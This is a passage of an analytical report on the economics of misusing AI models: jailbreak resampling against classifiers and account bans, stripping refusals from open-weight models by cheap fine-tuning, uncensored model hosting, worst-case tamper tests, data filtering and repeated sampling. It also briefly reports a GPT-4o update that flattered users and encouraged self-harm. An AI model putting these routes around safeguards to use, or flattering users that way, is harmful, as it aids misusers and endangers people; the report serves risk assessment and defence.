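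That protection is weaker if the misuser already has a good jailbreak. With the universal jailbreak from the earlier example, each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a usable answer past the classifier, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. Bans and identity checks are much better at preventing a misuser from searching for a jailbreak than at stopping a misuser who got one from someone else.

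The identity check also exposes the account holder. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, keeps the ID and selfie images. Anthropic can look at these records when necessary and will disclose data in response to valid legal processes, so investigators could connect flagged attempts to a name and a face. The risk grows with each banned account. If each one carried a 1% chance that the authorities would identify the misuser, losing 100 accounts would carry a 63% chance. For many people, that risk would be a greater deterrent than the financial cost.

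An identity check establishes who holds an account, but someone else may be using it. A reseller's customer can stay unknown to the provider even if the reseller has passed every check. OpenAI forbids account sharing, but it can enforce that rule only when it detects sharing.

### What providers tightened in 2026

Anthropic asks only some users to verify their identity, which it does when they use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks and for other safety or compliance reasons. TechRadar reported the start of these checks in April 2026, and by November the company was verifying businesses as well as individuals. It had already strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups in response to the copying campaigns.

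OpenAI began limiting the number of paid ChatGPT subscriptions per device and payment card around November 2, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report. The German consultancy ctsd's *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop people from running several cheap subscriptions to get a larger allowance. OpenAI has not published the thresholds, and signing out of one account does not make room for another. The limits should also make it more expensive for a misuser to keep spare accounts, but they would not directly affect API customers because they apply to subscriptions.

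The Chinese report adds that new OpenAI usage policies, due to take effect on November 20, require intermediaries that provide access to its models to get approval. The policies give OpenAI clearer grounds for closing a reseller's accounts, but the resellers described above already breach providers' terms.

### The cost to honest users

A provider that closes accounts quickly will close some by mistake. On November 8, many people complained on social media that OpenAI had banned them. 机器之心 found that most of the complaints concerned resold, shared or discounted accounts. But some people said they had never shared or resold anything, and one group had reportedly used only the free version, to read academic papers. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the bans when the report appeared, so the reason for them and the number of mistakes are unknown.

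Someone who loses an account may also lose saved prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients, and getting a mistaken ban reversed can take a long time. The same report describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher did some reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). OpenAI reinstated the researcher 11 days later, apologized and said that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

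A researcher whose requests are flagged 5% of the time has a 56% chance of being banned within 100 requests if the provider bans accounts at the fifth flag. Waiting for the tenth flag cuts that chance to 3%, but it also lets a misuser's account last twice as long, which lowers the cost of an answer in the hosted example from $2,010 to $1,010. The higher threshold doesn't protect the researcher for long either, since 1,000 requests would draw about 50 flags.

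Identity checks can also wrongly exclude customers. Tech Times UK reports that several holders of Russian passports lost access to Claude after verifying their identity. One lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service, and had made a subscription payment two days before losing access. Anthropic's published rules do not ban Russian citizens, and nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions.

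People who pass the check still give up some privacy. TechRadar found that users worried about how long the company would keep their documents and what else it might do with them. A leaked passport scan or face image can't be changed as easily as a leaked password. Giving up this privacy may also discourage people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist working under a hostile government.

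Anthropic replies that responsible use of a powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it. It says it asks only for the information it needs, and does not train models on the data or copy the images to its own systems. People can retry a failed check and appeal against a ban. OpenAI also offers appeals, and security researchers can apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Independent researchers who cannot meet the conditions or do not want to identify themselves remain subject to the ordinary rules.

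## What changes when the weights can be downloaded?

A misuser who runs a model on private hardware faces no flags, bans, rate caps or identity checks, and can switch off any classifier that comes with the weights. This corresponds to the hosted example with neither control in place, where a usable answer costs $1 instead of $2,010.

The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that later reached more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch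 to it. A misuser can therefore spread the effort of finding one universal jailbreak over any number of answers.

A private copy can also help with attacks on hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that misusers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. No provider flags attempts on the private copy, so the misuser has to send fewer suspicious attempts through an account.

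### Why resampling against refusals becomes unnecessary

The biggest change is that the misuser can retrain the model. Fine-tuning can raise *a*, the chance that an answer gets through, to nearly 1. Success then depends almost entirely on *q*, the chance that the answer is usable.

In the earlier example, removing every refusal cut the attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 230 to 45. The reduction is much larger for a model that refuses more reliably. If a model answers only one request in 1,000, and one answer in twenty is again usable, a 90% chance takes about 46,000 attempts with refusals and 45 without them.

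Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to remove refusals, so they have little reason to resample to get past them. They may still need many attempts because the model gives wrong or vague answers. Fine-tuning also changes which requests are hard. In the Best-of-N experiment, success rose slowly mainly because the models refused some requests almost every time. Without refusals, the hardest requests are the ones the model lacks the ability to answer.

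*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures something close to a × q. It multiplies a model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its accuracy on dangerous subjects, and calls the product effective dangerous capability. In biology, this score was below 0.05 for most unaltered models. Removing the safeguards raised it, with larger increases in larger models. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had been blocking an ability the models already had.

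### The price of removing refusals

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what had been the most capable open-weight model at its release to undo its safety training. They used one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned one refused five (0.6%). The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62% to 63%.

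The price soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost at less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It estimates that the same job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

If these low prices cut the set-up cost from $200 to $2.50 and the other invented values stay the same, downloading is cheaper than a hosted service with no controls from the third answer instead of the 205th.

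*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. The team altered each model in nine ways. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and chose the one that gave the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model's highest score was above 0.74. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had not been specially hardened, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

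Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93. These scores do not measure whether an answer is correct, so they are better evidence about a than about q.

Careless alterations can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability the model could lose, one way of altering Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that graders typically rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Another way of removing refusals left answer quality almost unchanged.

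An alteration may be worthwhile even if it substantially reduces quality. If it halved q in the example, from 0.05 to 0.025, a 90% chance of success would take 91 attempts. That is about twice as many as if q were unchanged, but still far fewer than the 230 needed with refusals in place.

### Altered models that anyone can download

Most misusers do not need to alter a model themselves. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other users had turned these into 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware.

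If Hugging Face deletes an original model, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few accounts could slow the supply of new ones.

Makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a tool that automates the process appeared, and about 338 a month after that. Before the tool, according to 10a Labs, the process required some knowledge of how the models work internally.

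*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site, using a different method and an earlier period. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them. They averaged 15,461 downloads, but one had about 20 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average.

Neither count measures how many people use the models to cause harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Most of the altered models are not among the most capable. About 41% of those 10a Labs identified have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good laptop. Models this small may write a convincing fraudulent message but are less likely to give reliable help with a difficult scientific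 task.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives access only to what a model can already do, but a well-funded misuser might also train it to do more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this possibility before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The researchers acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

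The researchers first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as difficult science questions. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve it at biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialist questions and improved the model's use of a web browser. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

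The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology training had a clear effect, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological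 risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cyber training achieved little. The released model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly after training, but chance could explain the increase, and every version did worse than o3. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

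Wallace and colleagues also tested whether more attempts would help. Taking the most common of several answers did not improve the biology scores. On the professional cyber challenges, they estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would be enough to solve 75% of them. Because the model never refused, resampling served only to get a better answer, not to get past refusals. They considered 367 attempts feasible for a well-resourced group working offline, such as one searching published code for flaws, but thought that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

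OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI considered the results when deciding to release the weights.

Outsiders could check only part of that conclusion. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. However, OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. It told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Under their agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the review.

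Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what a misuser could achieve. They acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that restoring biology texts left out of the original training might have helped more. They also didn't train the other open models this way, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than those measured in the comparison.

No developer appears to have published an equally thorough test of a 2026 open-weight model. The closest is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 did worse than the leading closed models, but in one of ten tries it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human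 expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so someone who wanted to misuse it this way would not need to remove any refusals. The assessment does not report what fine-tuning could add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

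### What a private copy still costs

The table applies the earlier formula for downloaded weights, F/n + c′/p′, to several values of the one-off cost F. The other invented values are unchanged (c′ = $0.01 and p′ = 0.5).

| Preparation | One-off cost | Cost of a single answer | Cost per answer for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model that someone else has altered | $0 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
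| Removing refusals at the 2024 price | $2.50 | $2.52 | $0.02 |
| Removing refusals at the 2023 price | $200 | $200.02 | $0.22 |
| Training for more ability, at $1 million | $1,000,000 | About $1 million | About $1,000 |

Training for more ability makes sense only if it greatly raises p′ and the misuser wants many answers. Compared with the hosted example at $2,010 per answer, it saves money only after about 500 answers. The gpt-oss results also suggest that such training may add little ability.

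The largest models need expensive hardware. According to Lermen and colleagues, a heavily compressed 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of memory to run. At the same ratio, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Renting them at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $54 an hour, even when the model was idle. Someone who wants only a few answers could therefore pay more per attempt than a customer of a hosted service, which shares its hardware among many users. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes even more computing power. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, but that one group can pass an altered copy to many others.

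Skill also matters, though less than it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. Those who lack the skill can use models that others have already altered. Training that makes a model more capable is harder to make available to a novice, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

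The last obstacle is knowledge that the model lacks. If the model never learned a fact, resampling can produce it only by a lucky guess, which the misuser would then have to recognise as correct. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or make it harder to add later.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One approach trains a finished model further so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning. Another, called unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Neither has worked well so far. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. When outsiders tested the best methods, the protection lasted only several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer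 than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. In a published model hardened with one of these methods, the highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than in the undefended version. But the hardened model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended version.

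The defences did better against a much weaker attack. After the researchers carefully tuned one of them, the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a careless attempt or keep an honest user from accidentally weakening the safeguards. But once a skilled attacker shares an altered copy, unskilled people can use it too. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing safeguards require more resources.

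### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data takes effect before the model has learned anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying how much text related to biological threats they removed from the training data.

The filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of specialist words, and more than 90% of documents pass without being flagged. A classifier then determines which flagged documents to discard. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

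The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about weapons-relevant biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, over ten times more than defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

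The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each GPU. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can make a $100 attack fail, whereas $2.50 would be enough to remove refusals. It does not show how well filtering would work against a group with $1 million to spend.

Filtering also fails if the misuser can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such texts itself. A different defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. They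 point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. That is less true if the difficult part is combining many documents or applying them to a particular problem.

Adding false information about biological threats to the training data gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Later results are mixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter for hazardous content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but did not have its biology data reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. Half of a dataset may still be plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues think the result suggests that the success of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it. They read the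 evidence as showing that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent a general tendency such as offensive language. Filtering could be especially difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

The evidence is weaker for models of biological sequences than for language models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a genetic model whose developers had excluded some dangerous data from training. It found that misusers might recover the missing abilities by fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the model's internal computations could be used to predict some dangerous properties about as well as a model trained without filtering.

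*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without data filtering. To measure the effect of filtering directly, the researchers trained protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering and calculated how much computing it would take to recover the lost ability. They also cite 2026 research which confirmed that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo than other defences.

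In November 2026, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) presented a stronger version of the idea, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text from a model's training data and also trained the model at intervals to become worse at predicting such text. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone. If the same ratio held for a dangerous subject, fine-tuning that cost $1,000 after filtering would cost more than $20,000. The method can make the model slightly worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved in larger models. The largest open models are more than 1,000 times the size of the one that gave the 20-fold figure.

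Developers may also want to keep the dangerous knowledge available for approved users. A newer technique concentrates that knowledge in a small part of the model during training, which the developer can remove before release. One training run then produces both a public version and a fuller version for approved users.

### Open weights run by other companies

A misuser who can't afford the hardware can pay a company that runs open models and may not check the requests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter in front of it, and on a third-party host that ran the official weights without one. This is one small audit, but it fits how Amazon's rules for storing traffic differ between models.

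Some hosts advertise models that don't refuse requests. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that ordered an altered version of an open model from an experienced maker. The service reported that this version refused only 2.2% of requests. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its altered models, so a 1,000-token request costs 0.02 cents, plus the charge for the answer. Customers don't need their own hardware or the skill to alter a model, and they pay nothing for set-up. However, the host may keep records of their requests, which they could avoid by running a model on private hardware.

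In the hosted formula, f and b are both zero for a host that does not monitor. A host that monitors can raise the cost on its own service, but a banned customer can take the same jailbreak to a competitor that runs the same weights. With a closed model, a misuser who loses access has to get another account with the same provider, buy from a reseller or start again with a different model. Monitoring by third-party hosts would therefore do most to stop people who need a very large model and cannot run it themselves, provided most hosts able to run it took part.

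### Fine-tuning through a hosted API

Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its provider can also remove refusals. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier research in which fine-tuning on a tiny set of examples through OpenAI's public service undermined a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it by accident.

The provider can screen the training data, mix in examples of safe behaviour during training, and test or repair the model before the customer uses it. It can do none of this with a private copy. Hossain and colleagues cite attacks with training data that screening does not recognise as harmful, so a provider that relies on screening alone may unknowingly serve a model that never refuses.

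The provider still runs the altered model, however, so classifiers and bans still apply. If fine-tuning raises p in the hosted example from 0.01 to 0.05 and the classifier continues to stop 90% of usable answers, the cost per answer falls from $2,010 to $402, plus the cost of the fine-tuning. With a private copy, it would fall to a few cents.

A banned misuser also loses the altered model. In the example, the misuser now needs 200 attempts, and so 20 accounts, per answer. If each new account requires a new round of fine-tuning at $50, every replacement costs $70 instead of $20, and a usable answer costs about $1,400. Repeating the same fine-tuning on 20 accounts would also be easy for the provider to detect. The misuser saves much more if the provider exempts fine-tuned models from its classifiers or does not count their flags, because the misuser can then keep one altered model and use it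 as often as the rate limit allows.

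## Can unlimited sampling make up for a weaker model?

The most capable models run only on hosted services with safeguards, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them. Someone who removes the refusals from a private copy of an open-weight model is then limited mainly by the model's mistakes. Repeated attempts can overcome those mistakes only if the model sometimes gets the task right and the misuser can tell which answer is right.

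### Coverage

Coverage is the share of tasks in a set that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. It is calculated like ASR@N, but it measures ability instead of how often safeguards fail.

To estimate it, researchers make N attempts at each task, with N at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, C. The chance that k attempts picked at random from the N include a correct one is

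1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, the chance that a random five include a correct one is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Averaging this figure over all tasks gives the coverage at k = 5. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would give only 67%, and that simpler method is too low on average.

### A weaker model that overtook stronger ones

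*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

The clearest case in "Large Language Monkeys" used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems reported on GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $0.0072, so 250 attempts cost $1.80 per problem.

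A few attempts with a cheaper model solved more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. With the same supporting software, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With the same amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, but the larger model almost always did better on programming contest problems.

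Models from the same family had similarly shaped coverage curves on a given task, shifted along the logarithmic axis for the number of attempts. So if a small model needs 50 times as many attempts as a larger one to reach 20% coverage, it should also need about 50 times as many to reach 40%. The small model is then cheaper only if each of its attempts costs less than a fiftieth as much as one of the larger model's.

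Some very weak models improved greatly with more attempts. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be luck, because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses at a number will sometimes hit it. On the programming contest problems, however, none of the eight Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect these models had seen too little code in training.

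### Ability as a function of the computing budget

A modern agent can work for hours on one attempt, so the length of each attempt matters as well as the number. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of agents with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

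When a model's success rate rises steadily with each doubling of its token budget, further gains soon require very large budgets. For example, a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million would need another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, to reach 55%. Longer attempts can also waste tokens. As the budget per attempt grows, the number of tokens used per success first falls, because fewer promising attempts are cut short, and later rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

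AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect in human working time. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that the leading models in July 2026 completed 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that time from about 2 hours to 14. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the human time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

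Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty attempts of 1 million tokens each would use as much computing as one 30-million-token attempt that might succeed, but all thirty would probably fail.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. The table gives averages over six closed models.

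| Test | One long attempt | At least one success in ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the token budget across shorter attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer in one go. On the other three tests, it helped only when the total budget was near the maximum, because each attempt still needed enough tokens to make progress.

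On all five tests, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget across several attempts, apparently because they already solve more tasks in a single attempt. But they usually gained more from a longer attempt. So extra attempts tend to narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, while longer attempts tend to widen it. This suggests that sampling is least likely to make up for a weaker model on long projects. The evidence is tentative for open-weight models, because only six models were tested and none were open.

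### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody knows which one. Only someone who can pick a good answer from ten attempts would get the 28-point gain on HealthBench.

Brown and colleagues found a large gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. On MATH, the coverage of Llama 3 8B, meaning the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tried three automatic ways of choosing one answer from the collection, including a majority vote and a separate model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced correct answers to hard problems, but those answers were too rare to win a vote, and the scoring model failed to pick them out.

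Feedback also makes a model's repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models keep submitting new answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they were not. Even the smaller gain depends on someone being able to identify the right submission afterwards. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot found that using a language model as a judge could recover much of this loss on some tests, so checking may become easier as models improve.

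A program can check whether an exploit works by running it, so a hundred failed attempts use only computing time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could compromise recent versions of Firefox with about $1,000 of computing.

Software tests are sometimes wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. On 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct. Accepting a wrong solution is worse for anyone who acts on it than rejecting a correct one, which only means that more attempts are needed.

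Advice on an unfamiliar laboratory procedure has no such automatic test, so the misuser has to rely on an imperfect check. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer, along with a share *e* of the wrong ones. If a share *r* of the model's answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right is

r / (r + e(1 − r))

In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are right and the checker accepts 5% of wrong ones, about 17% of accepted answers are right. The table shows how this share changes with a better model or checker.

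| Share of the model's answers that are right | Right among accepted answers, if the checker accepts 5% of wrong ones | Right among accepted answers, if it accepts 0.1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

More attempts don't change these shares, but a second check can raise them. The 17% would rise to 80% if the second check also accepted 5% of wrong answers and its errors were independent of the first check's. A second check that accepts the same wrong answers as the first wouldn't raise the share at all.

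Suppose that testing an answer in a laboratory costs $500 and takes a week. With the weak model and the 5% checker, a misuser would test six answers on average before finding a right one, which would cost $3,000 and take six weeks. Without the checker, they would need 100 tests, which would cost $50,000 and take almost two years. With a stronger model that is right half the time, they would need only two tests even without a checker, so one answer from that model is more useful to them than a hundred conflicting answers from the weaker one.

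This calculation favors the misuser because it assumes each test gives a clear result. A novice's experiment may fail through poor technique even when the instructions are right, and the novice may then throw away the one good answer.

### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates of the gap look for the date when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a public index of general ability, and Epoch AI uses an index of its own. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, combines public tests with unpublished ones. Two other estimates cover only cyber ability: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

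| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |

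Part of the variation comes from timing. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The long-term trend is unclear. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from a range of 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025.

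Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are, though this is disputed. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading models on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests. On the public GPQA Diamond questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished software test, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for well-known tests but not for tests they haven't seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, but outsiders can't rerun the unpublished ones.

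The newsletter Interconnects argues that a combined index can hide a very poor result on one test, and suggests that a leading index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. It predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where training data is plentiful and programs can check the results. Repeated attempts also help most under those conditions.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that open models have caught up on capability and price. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its own analysis of task length still puts them about 4.4 months behind. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated open models because it did not adjust its set-up to suit them. On short cyber tasks, the models AISI matched at a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt still matched when the budget rose to 50 million.

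A lag of three to eight months is a reasonable range, and the higher figures are more likely for unfamiliar or specialised work. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would lengthen the developers' lead, but it wouldn't affect a misuser who can't use those models.

### Tasks within reach and tasks out of reach

The number of extra attempts needed to make up for an open model's lag depends on how often the model succeeds at the particular task, so that number can't be calculated from the lag in months alone.

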